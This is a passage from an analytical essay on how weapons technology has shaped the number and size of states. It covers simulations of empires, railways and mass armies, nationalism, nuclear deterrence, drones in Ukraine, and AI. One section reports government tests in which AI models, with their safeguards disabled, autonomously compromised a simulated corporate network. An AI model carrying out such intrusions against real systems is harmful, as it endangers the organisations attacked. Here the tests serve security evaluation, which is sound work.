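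Turchin and colleagues used historical maps to measure how often states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres had controlled each square, and compared this with the simulation's results. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. This fell to 16 per cent when they removed the effect of military technology, 17 per cent when they scattered the technology at random instead of starting it beside the steppe, and 48 per cent when they removed the effect of mountains.

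The experiment shows that a few assumptions can roughly reproduce where empires appeared, and that the steppe is essential to the result. It cannot show that the assumed process happened, because other processes could produce a similar map. For example, large states also form near the steppe in Ko and colleagues' theory of China, but they form because of the threat from raiders, and conquerors don't need to spread their institutions.

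Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the simulation from scratch in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*. They obtained nearly the same maps and a similar or better fit, but found that the original program did not quite match its published description. For instance, technology in the program spreads only in the direction of an attempted attack.

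Their more serious criticism is that the simulation reproduces how often a place belonged to some large state, but not the size or shape of individual states. In the area of the Roman Empire, a typical run produces many tiny polities and an occasional large one, because every polity has at least a 5 per cent chance of breaking up at each two-year step.

Madge and colleagues then made polities more likely to attack their weaker neighbours. Large states appeared almost everywhere in the model, including places where few existed in reality, and the fit for the first thousand years fell from 66 to 22 per cent. The place where the military technology began no longer mattered much. This is a problem because conquerors do look for weak targets, as Qin did. A more realistic version would need something else to stop conquest in the regions that stayed divided, such as alliances or the loss of strength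 with distance.

### Tests on the Seshat databank

Statistical work on maps has found similar geographical patterns. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) compared several social and ecological explanations and found that how long a region had farmed and how far it was from the steppe predicted where large societies developed. But distance from the steppe doesn't change over time, so researchers need dates to tell whether cavalry came before or after large states.

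In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used records of 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BC to AD 1900, held in Seshat, a databank of world history. They measured a society's scale by combining its population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. They then tried to predict its scale a century later, using more than 100,000 combinations of its present scale and 17 possible causes. These causes included irrigation, trade, religion, class divisions, farming and weapons.

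The best predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry. Productive farming and a long history of farming also helped. Models based on trade, irrigation and public works fitted much worse. In the equation Turchin and colleagues estimated, a society that acquires both iron and cavalry is about twice as large after one century as it would otherwise have been, and the effect builds up over later centuries. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The largest empires then stayed at about that size for nearly two thousand years.

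Dates help to separate cause from effect, since an empire cannot have caused a weapon that arrived three centuries before it formed. This matters because, as *Rise of the war machines* points out, many scholars think that larger and better-connected societies drove the development of weapons, not the other way round. Turchin and colleagues reply that stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have caused the invention. Their argument is less convincing about adoption, because China had to work hard to obtain enough horses, and a small, poor state might not have managed it.

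A common cause could also explain the order of events. The regions that got cavalry early were mostly those that nomads could raid, and the raids may have pushed farming peoples to unite. The variable also combines cavalry with iron, which improved farm tools too, so it does not show how much each contributed. Turchin and colleagues think cavalry mattered more, because the delay before the first very large empires varied much more across regions when measured from the arrival of iron than from that of cavalry.

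In Hawaii, a larger state followed new weapons much more closely. When Captain Cook arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms shared the islands. Western weapons became available soon afterwards, and one chief, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago. Turchin and colleagues cite this as an example of new weapons producing a larger state. The case does not show what would have happened if all the chiefs had obtained the same weapons at once, as the rulers of western Europe more or less did with cannon.

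The databank analysis measures the scale of societies, not their number, so even if cavalry caused larger empires, we can infer little about how many independent states remained. Several large empires could grow side by side. The results also need checking against other data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, lists eight quantitative studies of how complex societies developed, and six use Seshat. If the databank has the wrong date for the arrival of cavalry in a region, studies that rely on that date will share the mistake.

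## Evidence since 1800: larger armies, then more and smaller states

Historians can date changes in armies, railways and borders after 1800 almost to the year. In the nineteenth century armies grew and Europe's states became fewer, which fits Bean's argument. In the twentieth century the number of states rose sharply, although weapons kept getting more powerful and expensive. Either weapons had stopped favouring large states, or military strength no longer decided which states survived.

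### The low point in Europe

Europe lost most of its small states before it had railways. *Forever small?* (Kolnberger 2024) cites Matthias Maass's counts of up to 427 small states in Europe after 1648 and only 77 in 1813, when Napoleon's empire dominated the continent. Abramson's maps show 215 states of all sizes in 1790, so Maass evidently includes units that Abramson leaves out. Territorial concentration also jumped during the Napoleonic wars. Cederman and colleagues put it at 0.23 in 1790 and above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, although the later figure comes from a different atlas.

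The number of states then kept falling. In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues count about sixty states in Europe in 1816 and about a third as many in 1914. Mergers of small states hardly affect concentration, which depends mostly on the largest states.

Italy and Germany account for most of this later fall. In 1859 Piedmont, with the help of a French army, took Lombardy from Austria, and by 1861 it had absorbed most of the peninsula through invasion and popular votes. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and annexed Hanover, Frankfurt and Nassau. The southern German states joined the German Empire in 1871, after fighting beside Prussia against France. Bavaria kept its king and, in peacetime, command of its own army.

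Because these unions combined conquest with consent, they are better evidence about merging than most of the earlier cases. Fear of France gave the southern Germans a military reason to work with Prussia, but they already had an alliance for that, so it doesn't explain why they went on to form a union. Nationalism is the obvious candidate. Müller-Crepon, Girardin and Cederman (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, find that states were more likely to expand where their dominant ethnic group also lived across the border.

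States were growing outside Europe too. In *The Incredible Shrinking State*, Lake and O'Mahony (2004) find that the average state nearly doubled in area between 1816 and 1876. They attribute this to a growing number of federal democracies, which tend to be large, and suggest that greater economies of scale in government may have made such states possible. The United States fits this description, but it took much of its new land from Native American peoples, who don't appear in lists of recognised states.

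### Railways and armies of millions

Before railways, an army had to carry its ammunition and find much of its food on the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly in part because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railways removed this limit, while the telegraph let generals command the much larger forces that resulted. France first used railways for war on a large scale in 1859, during the campaign that began Italy's unification.

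Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table covers only years in which a great power was at war.

| Century | Average army | Largest army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 12,500,000 | 3.4% |

They then looked for changes at particular dates and found that wartime armies were about two million men larger after 1859 than before, with the share of the population under arms 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no significant change after 1789, although many political scientists credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman's review of the economic history of war, takes the more usual view that the Revolutionary and Napoleonic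 conflicts changed the nature of warfare. Both can be right, because warfare can change without the average army taking a larger share of the population.

The history of conscription gives some support to the emphasis on railways. An army of millions needed the middle classes as well as the poor. Several governments conscripted men long before 1789 but usually let the rich avoid service, and Napoleon's France allowed a man to buy a replacement. Prussia formally ended such exemptions in 1813. Most other powers did so only after railways had spread: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, France permanently in 1905 and Britain in 1916.

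Onorato and colleagues also tested the effect of railways on army size. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. When they controlled for track length, the estimated increase in army size after 1859 fell from two million men to about 219,000, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other research gives some reason to doubt that governments built railways because they were planning large wars. It suggests that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways, and that those that did so then built less new track. In an earlier draft, Onorato and colleagues used the railways of neighbouring smaller countries to predict each great power's network, and the result held.

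The case that railways made huge armies possible is convincing, but it is less clear that they caused governments to raise them. The share of the population under arms was no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth, even though the nineteenth century's last forty years came after 1859. For Britain, the only country with an unbroken series, estimating the dates of change from the data gives 1914 and 1954. Much of the estimated railway effect therefore probably comes from the two world wars, and track length may also be a proxy for steel, factories and other industry.

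Railways should have helped populous states most. Suppose a country of 40 million people fights a country of 5 million, and each puts 2 per cent of its people under arms. The larger country has 800,000 soldiers and the smaller has 100,000. If the district they are fighting over can feed 100,000 men on each side, then without railways the larger country can use its other 700,000 only elsewhere. With railways, it can send all 800,000. Railways also reduced the loss of strength with distance that Boulding described. For both reasons, the century after 1859 should have been the best time in history for large states to conquer small ones.

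After 1970 wartime armies shrank again, by more than a million men on average. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to precision weapons, which let a country destroy distant targets without sending a large army. Soviet planners feared in the late 1970s that such weapons would defeat their plan to push a huge army quickly across Europe. Great powers that had acquired cruise missiles mobilised a share of their population about 1.3 percentage points smaller. This evidence is weaker than that on railways, because few great powers fought wars after 1970, and replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the equations gives similar results.

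Weapons may still have favoured large states even as armies shrank. As precision weapons made the number of soldiers less important, wealth may have come to matter more. A country of five million can give rifles to its conscripts more easily than it can pay for satellites and a missile industry.

### Europe's states since 1914

European territorial concentration began to fall at the end of the First World War. The last column shows how many equal-sized states would give the same concentration, calculated from Cederman and colleagues' figures.

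| Period | Concentration | Equivalent number of equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 19th century | above 0.30 | about 3 |
| Between the world wars | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Second World War peak | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Cold War | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| After the Soviet and Yugoslav break-ups | 0.17 | 5.9 |

Europe had last been this divided in the early seventeenth century. As with the earlier rise, one large state may account for much of the change. If a state covering 45 per cent of the map breaks into one of 35 per cent and five of 2 per cent each, concentration falls by about 0.08. The Soviet collapse could therefore explain most of the fall from 0.26 to 0.17, even if states were not generally shrinking.

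The timing is a serious problem for any explanation based on weapons alone. Concentration first fell around 1918, when armies of millions were normal and precision weapons did not exist. Large states had the military advantages that Bean's explanation relies on, but several still broke up. Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire disappeared, and Russia lost Finland, Poland and the Baltic countries.

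### Counting the world's states

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945, 99 in 1960, 144 in 1975, 159 in 1990 and 193 in 2011. The 1945 figure understates the number of states because it leaves out defeated countries such as Italy and Japan and neutral ones such as Sweden. But the number of small states did rise, from 50 in 1945 to 106 in 1973 by Maass's counts, as Kolnberger reports them. Most of the new states were former colonies, and the Soviet and Yugoslav break-ups added about twenty more.

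In Lake and O'Mahony's data, the average area of a state fell by half over the twentieth century. The data exclude colonies, so Britain's loss of India does not make Britain smaller. If colonies count as part of the empires that controlled them, the fall was much steeper. About 50 states shared the world's roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica in 1900, and about 190 did in 2000, so the average fell from 2.7 million square kilometres to 0.7 million.

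Whether the world has more states now than two centuries ago depends on what counts as a state. *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation* (Papanikos, 2026) gives 36 states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, gives about 219 for 1820. A commonly cited list has only 23 for that year because it includes only states that had diplomats from both Britain and France, which excludes nearly all states outside Europe and the Americas. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) identifies 482 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2016.

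By Butcher and Griffiths's count, colonial conquest removed most of the world's states during the nineteenth century, and decolonisation roughly restored the number. Korea and Cambodia, for example, lost their independence and later regained it. The rise in the number of states since 1945 therefore looks more like a reversal of colonial conquest than a new trend towards small states.

This also weakens Papanikos's explanation that rising incomes, literacy and human rights made independence easier and more attractive. His measure of development accounts for the rise in the number of states, except for its acceleration after 1960. But he has only 21 observations, one for each decade, and his starting figure leaves out most of the states that colonisers later destroyed.

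### Nationalism and the cost of control

Müller-Crepon and colleagues think ethnic nationalism was the main reason states stopped growing. Nationalists want each nation to have its own state. This encourages union when one nation is spread across several states, as the Germans were, and secession when one state contains several nations, as Austria-Hungary did. Using maps of borders and ethnic groups, they find that ethnically divided states tended to shrink, and that nationalism has broken up more territory than it has united since the nineteenth century.

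Nationalism fits the events of 1918 and 1991 better than any change in weapons does. It also fits decolonisation, although many new African and Asian states contained several peoples and kept borders that Europeans had drawn. Colonial rule depended on local soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Once enough of them refused to cooperate, an empire could win nearly every battle and still spend more on keeping a territory than the territory brought in.

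On this explanation, weapons may have favoured large states as strongly as before, but size stopped deciding survival because large, divided states had become expensive to hold together. In the earlier illustration of defence costs, this would be a rise in the cost of control, which reduces the cheapest size of a state even if the fixed cost of defence stays high.

### Open trade

A small country that can sell abroad does not need a large home market. Lake and O'Mahony think this allowed small unitary democracies, which have one central government, to prosper in the twentieth century. They add that no single variable appears to explain the whole trend. *Globalization and Political Structure* theorizes that countries first grow as opportunities for trade increase, because conquest removes borders that hinder trade. Later, governments can remove these barriers by forming international unions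 instead, and countries become smaller.

Trade could pay for independence long before this, as it did for Italian cities. In northern Sumatra, according to the review of Butcher and Griffiths's book, pepper revenues similarly supported dozens of half-independent local rulers at the expense of the sultanate of Aceh.

Open trade reduces what people lose by living in a small state, which is one side of the balance in Alesina and Spolaore's model. It does not stop a large neighbour from invading, and Kuwait's oil exports made it a more attractive target for Iraq in 1990. Trade therefore helps explain why regions wanted to separate, but not how they survived afterwards. The European states created in 1918 kept their separate governments even when world trade collapsed in the 1930s, until Germany and the Soviet Union attacked many of them.

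### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, skilled engineers and some means of delivery, so it has a high fixed cost, the kind Bean thought would ruin small polities. But a country that can pay this cost does not have to match its enemy's arsenal, because a nuclear deterrent depends mostly on whether a few warheads would get through. In the contests that Hirshleifer and Teng described, by contrast, a side's chances depend on how its effort compares with its rival's.

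Suppose that a small state has n warheads and each has a chance q of surviving a surprise attack and reaching its target. The chance that at least one arrives is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in ten, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 41 per cent with five warheads, 88 per cent with twenty and more than 99 per cent with fifty. At the higher figures a conqueror would probably lose his capital, so he has little to gain from invading, even if he has thousands of warheads himself. Israel, with about ten million people, almost certainly has nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which is poor and has about 26 million people, has tested them.

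This is the best example since 1800 of a weapon that removed the advantage of size, but only for states able to build a deterrent. States too small or poor to do so are still at a disadvantage, while a state just above that threshold gains a great deal. Size can also matter again if the larger state reduces q. Good enough missile defences, or sensors that can find every launcher, might cut q to one in a hundred, and twenty warheads would then give only an 18 per cent chance of retaliation.

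The threat of nuclear retaliation is also more believable when a state's existence is at stake than when it might lose a remote district. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024, although both Britain and Russia had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons cannot hold a country together either. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up.

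Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the other 180 or so cannot owe their survival to arsenals of their own. Nuclear powers protect some of them through alliances, and fear of a nuclear war may discourage great powers from fighting over others. But the same fear can help an attacker. Russia's arsenal is probably one reason NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but not troops. Nuclear weapons give a few medium-sized states a strong reason not to merge, but they explain little of the rise in the number of small states.

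### The norm against conquest and the powers behind it

In *State Death*, a study of two centuries of invasion and occupation, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal finds that states lying between two rivals were the most likely to die. She argues that the United States imposed an international norm against conquest, which has largely prevented violent takeovers since 1945. Her 2022 article *The Return of Conquest?* points out that the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq removed governments but left the borders in place.

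The effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of the power behind it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army within seven months, so either could explain Kuwait's survival. Africa is better evidence for the rule itself. African governments agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they had inherited, and attempts to conquer a neighbour have been rare there, even though many states had weak armies and no great power committed to defending them.

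Great powers protected small states before there was a general norm. Kolnberger describes how they guaranteed neutral countries such as Luxembourg in the nineteenth century to keep them from becoming a cause of war. During the Cold War the superpowers competed for the friendship of even the tiniest new states. Such protection lets a small state survive without being strong itself, for as long as the protector is willing and able to help. Weapons may still have favoured size, since a protector is useful only because it is strong.

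Causation could also run the other way. Lake and O'Mahony (2009) argue in *Territory and war* that smaller states are part of the reason for fewer wars over land, because larger national territories are more valuable to fight over. They find relatively strong support for this in the pattern of wars since 1815. The spread of nuclear weapons, American dominance and the new norm all date from about 1945, so we cannot tell from the fall in conquest after that date how much each contributed.

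### Whether recent wars have weakened the norm

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 and claimed four more regions that September. Fazal's article describes the invasion as the most threatening test of the norm since the Second World War. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues write in their book that the norm still holds in most places but faces growing pressure from nationalists, especially since Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in January 2025.

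Votes at the United Nations support the view that the norm against conquest has weakened. In February 2023, 141 countries backed a General Assembly resolution that upheld Ukraine's borders and demanded a Russian withdrawal. Two years later, a similar resolution received only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. Some governments may have changed their votes to help peace talks or to please Washington, not because they had come to accept conquest. But if the norm depends on American support, as Fazal argues, the American vote is a worse sign than the drop in support from other countries.

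The norm also protects only states that others recognise. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian enclave inside Azerbaijan's legal borders, had governed itself and kept its own soldiers for three decades. Azerbaijan conquered it in September 2023, and nearly all of its more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The polity's disappearance did not change the count of recognised states.

A weaker norm would not necessarily bring back the conquests of the nineteenth century. Cederman and colleagues cite Russia's struggle to take territory in Ukraine as evidence that nationalism, as well as international norms, makes large conquests very difficult. Ukraine had less than a third of Russia's population and no nuclear weapons, but its people were willing to fight, foreign governments supplied money and arms, and cheap drones inflicted heavy losses on the Russian army when it advanced.

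## Evidence from current weapons and AI systems

The drones that have slowed the Russian army in Ukraine are very cheap, so they seem to be the opposite of the expensive siege guns that Bean thought had ruined small polities. AI systems are harder to classify as cheap or expensive, because a company can spend enormous sums building a model and then rent it out for a few dollars an hour. In Bean's argument the cost of entry matters, while in Hirshleifer's it matters whether extra spending brings disproportionate gains. The spread of cannon also shows that an advantage may not last once rivals have the same weapon.

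### Cheap drones and the front line in Ukraine

Most drones at the front are small craft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. According to *DroneShield-AI* (2026), Ukrainian pilots have destroyed main battle tanks with commercial drones costing $500. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, write that drones cause between 75 and 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line zone. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, uses the term "affordable precise mass" to mean that accuracy once available only to rich states is now cheap enough to use in bulk. He thinks the change may be comparable to the one that Roberts and Parker described for firearms.

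In ground combat, drones have so far mostly helped defenders. Soldiers who gather for an attack usually suffer losses before they reach the enemy, so Russia has largely stopped using big formations and sends forward groups of a few men. It therefore cannot gain the advantage that massed fire provides under Lanchester's square law. Drones also cost far less than the vehicles they destroy. If only one $500 drone in twenty destroys its target, a defender spends $10,000 to destroy a tank that may have cost $3 million.

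The front has barely moved as a result. One group that maps it estimates that Russia gained 14 square kilometres in May 2026, and another estimates 82. Even at the higher rate, Russia would need about a century to take 100,000 square kilometres, roughly a sixth of Ukraine. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief Valery Zaluzhnyi says this is because drones control the air just above the battlefield, and Russia's advantage in manpower cannot overcome that.

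But drones can also help an attacker. Horowitz and colleagues largely credit drones for an advance in February 2026, when Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days. Large numbers of drones also did not stop Russia from gaining ground throughout 2025, when Ukraine made about four million of them. The Kyiv Independent attributes the stall in Russia's advance in 2026 partly to better ways of dealing with the small groups that slip through Ukrainian lines. Zagorodnyuk himself warns that the advantage of defence may not last.

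Behind the front, the costs favour the attacker. Russia has recently launched almost a thousand long-range drones in a night, and air defences often have to use missiles that cost far more than the drones they shoot down. When nineteen Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, stopping them cost much more than the drones themselves. To use invented prices, if an attacker sends 1,000 drones at $50,000 each and the defender fires a $1 million missile at half of them, the attacker spends $50 million and the defender $500 million. The same technology that makes land expensive to take can therefore make it cheap to destroy things on that land. Taking land matters more for the number of states, because a country can lose many power stations and still keep its territory and government.

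### The scale that cheap weapons require

A criminal gang can obtain a single drone, but holding a long front uses up millions. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million in 2025. That is a 900-fold increase. At $500 each, the 2025 output would cost about $2.25 billion, and longer-range models cost more.

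A handful of firms may make most of Ukraine's drones, although the average output in these figures, less than 9,000 drones a year, suggests a large number of small workshops. Zagorodnyuk writes that large Ukrainian companies make several thousand drones a day, while the whole country made about 12,000 a day in 2025. If output is that concentrated, drone production has scale economies even though drones are simple to build. A castle or a single small town could not support an industry of this size.

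Dispersing arms production still has a military benefit. Horowitz and colleagues find that Russian strikes have not meaningfully reduced Ukraine's production, partly because Ukraine has no single large factory or shipyard for Russia to destroy. A shortage of money has limited production more than the strikes have. Ukraine has between $25 billion and $40 billion of arms-making capacity that it underuses for lack of capital, and the European Union has set aside €6 billion of a planned €90 billion loan for drones.

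Ukraine also depends on foreign suppliers. Nearly all its drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 per cent still did in 2025. Russia has a similar weakness. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russian use of Starlink, an American satellite internet service, on long-range drones. A small polity that could afford to build drones might still be unable to use them if a foreign company or government cut off its parts or communications.

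### Whether drones help the weaker side

RANE (2025), a risk-analysis company, argues that inexpensive drones let agile defenders inflict heavy losses on even the largest militaries. Zagorodnyuk's figures support this. Drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties, so each person in them causes about sixteen times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. This comparison somewhat understates what other soldiers contribute, since infantry have to hold the line that the drones protect. But even a much smaller difference would be valuable to a country short of soldiers.

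Other writers think the benefit to the weaker side is temporary. Russia has more people, a larger economy and an older arms industry, and according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, it copies successful Ukrainian ideas at scale. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Russia is making more glide bombs and has invested heavily in medium-range drones with Chinese backing, while Ukraine does not have enough electronic jammers to protect areas 30 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of how access to AI spreads, observes that cheap drones gave more people access to military power, but that the advantage shrank once both sides had them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the effect of AI and drones on the balance between attack and defence "genuinely unsettled".

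The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Ukraine is almost certainly better off than it would be in a war of tanks and artillery alone, because Russia had far more of both. Whether drones favour small states in general depends on what happens after both sides have built as many as they can afford. The war is only one test of that, and Ukraine is a medium-sized country with rich allies. A state with two million people and no allies would be a better test.

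The evidence on the speed of copying is clearer. Zagorodnyuk describes design changes that reach the front within months, weeks or sometimes days. Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms and volunteer groups that work closely with front-line units, while the Russian state directs most development centrally. Each country leads in some areas. If the decentralised method kept producing better weapons, it would give Ukraine an advantage that did not depend on size, but Russia can copy a good design without adopting the system that produced it.

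### AI attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. Its hardest test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compromised the network without human help, although its designers had not planted a way in. As recently as April 2026, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

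| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attackers. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users. The test resembled an attack on a well-built castle with no garrison or relieving army, so it is better evidence about how models fare against fixed defences than about how they would fare against active defenders.

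The low price also covers only the use of a model that somebody else has paid to train. A government that rents a model depends on a company that can withdraw it, and the public version has safeguards that AISI's test version lacked. A government that wants to control its own model has to train one, steal one or find one that a developer has released. In this respect, the $168 attack is more like hiring Italian mercenaries for a season than owning a siege train.

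A lead in this field can also disappear quickly. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consulting firm in which only one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could at first complete an attack on a live network. Other models then caught up with the help of a cheap piece of additional software, without a new data centre or further training.

### Software that comes with a proof

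AI can strengthen defence too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its Claude model had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. In a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude wrote the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software.

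The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted this change. In *Prediction* (2025), he points out that it does little harm if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checking program rejects it and makes the model try again. People have to trust only the checker, which is small and has itself been verified.

A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, whereas an ordinary repair removes one known flaw. An attacker who spends ten times as much looking for a flaw in that class will still find nothing. In Hirshleifer's terms, the attacker's extra effort has no effect within the area the proof covers.

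Claude's software proofs offer limited protection. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs will not crash or misuse memory when given inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the computer. They cannot stop an employee from giving away a password, or a technician from making a mistake like the one in AISI's test network.

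Partial protection can leave much of a network's risk in place. Suppose an intruder needs one weak point, and a network has 20 parts that each have a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The chance of at least one weak point is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If the owner proves 15 of the parts safe, the chance is still 41 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent only when 19 are proven safe. Real networks have several layers of defence, so an intruder often needs more than one weak point, but closing the last few gaps still brings a disproportionate share of the benefit.

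Repairs are also much slower than discovery. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an earlier Anthropic project found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 by May 2026 and confirmed about nine in ten, but software maintainers had completed only 97 fixes. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. An attacker doesn't need this review, because he can try a flaw and see whether it works.

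Anthropic's security team finds some reassurance in the history of automated bug-finding tools. When these tools first came into wide use, people feared that they would mainly help attackers. The tools did help attackers, but they later became an important part of defence. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because the tools could not carry out an attack by themselves.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side AI favours overall, because the balance can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of an attack or the temptation to start one. The number of independent powers depends on the narrower question of whether a small power can afford to keep a much richer one from disabling its systems. Neither AISI's test nor Anthropic's proofs answer that question. A test that gave AI attackers ten times the budget of AI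 defenders would come much closer to answering it, particularly if it also varied the ratio.

### Concentrated computing power

Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few sites hold a large share of them. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. The study uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips that power would support.

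Cottier and Bye estimate that the Chinese site has about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the same computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, an older chip from the American company Nvidia. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028, and they found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed it.

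Comparing only the largest sites could mislead, because China might have spread its chips over many smaller ones. Epoch AI's sales figures allow a rough check. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. Even if all of them had been the better type, their combined capacity would equal about 1.1 million H100s, roughly the same as Colossus 2 alone. This total leaves out China's chips from other makers, but one unusual building clearly doesn't account for the whole gap.

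Part of the gap comes from chip quality. Huawei's better chip has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's recent chips have 2.5 times. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in performance and efficiency to American export controls, so the concentration is partly the result of a political choice and could shrink if the controls ended or Huawei caught up. Chinese firms are also adding computing capacity. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans a site with at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips.

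Computing power therefore has a high cost of entry, but its effect on military strength is much less certain. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps cheap drones hit their targets can matter more strategically than a far more powerful general model put to harmless use. The comparison is a little lopsided, because the owner of the general model could also put it to military use. Still, a drone's guidance system needs far less computing power than Colossus 2 provides.

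Nuclear weapons also limit what a large lead could achieve. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's warheads in a surprise attack, or stop every one launched in return. The attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move launchers at random or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear-armed rival.

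Fearon's argument applies only to states with a secure nuclear force, and it depends on what leaders believe. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that fear of a disarming attack might lead a government to strike first even if such an attack were technically impossible. Fearon worries more that AGI would put biological and other weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. That would weaken the advantage of large states without making small ones safer.

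### How an AI lead spreads

AI models are easier to copy than chips. A developer that releases a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone with suitable computers run and modify it. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Rivals can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They then benefit from research that the stronger model's developer largely paid for.

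Commey lists distillation, theft, leaks, independent development and foreign releases among the ways to get a substitute for a model that its owner withholds. He gives each route a certain chance of succeeding in any short period and adds these chances together. If distillation and a foreign release would each take two years on average, a rival who can use either would wait one year on average. Blocking one route therefore delays a rival less when several others remain open.

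Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43, so 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one within a year. These times are assumptions, not measurements, and a substitute has to match only the ability that matters. Under these assumptions, keeping an AI model secret can delay defenders more than the attackers that secrecy is supposed to stop. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because release also gives the model to careless or malicious people who could not have obtained it otherwise.

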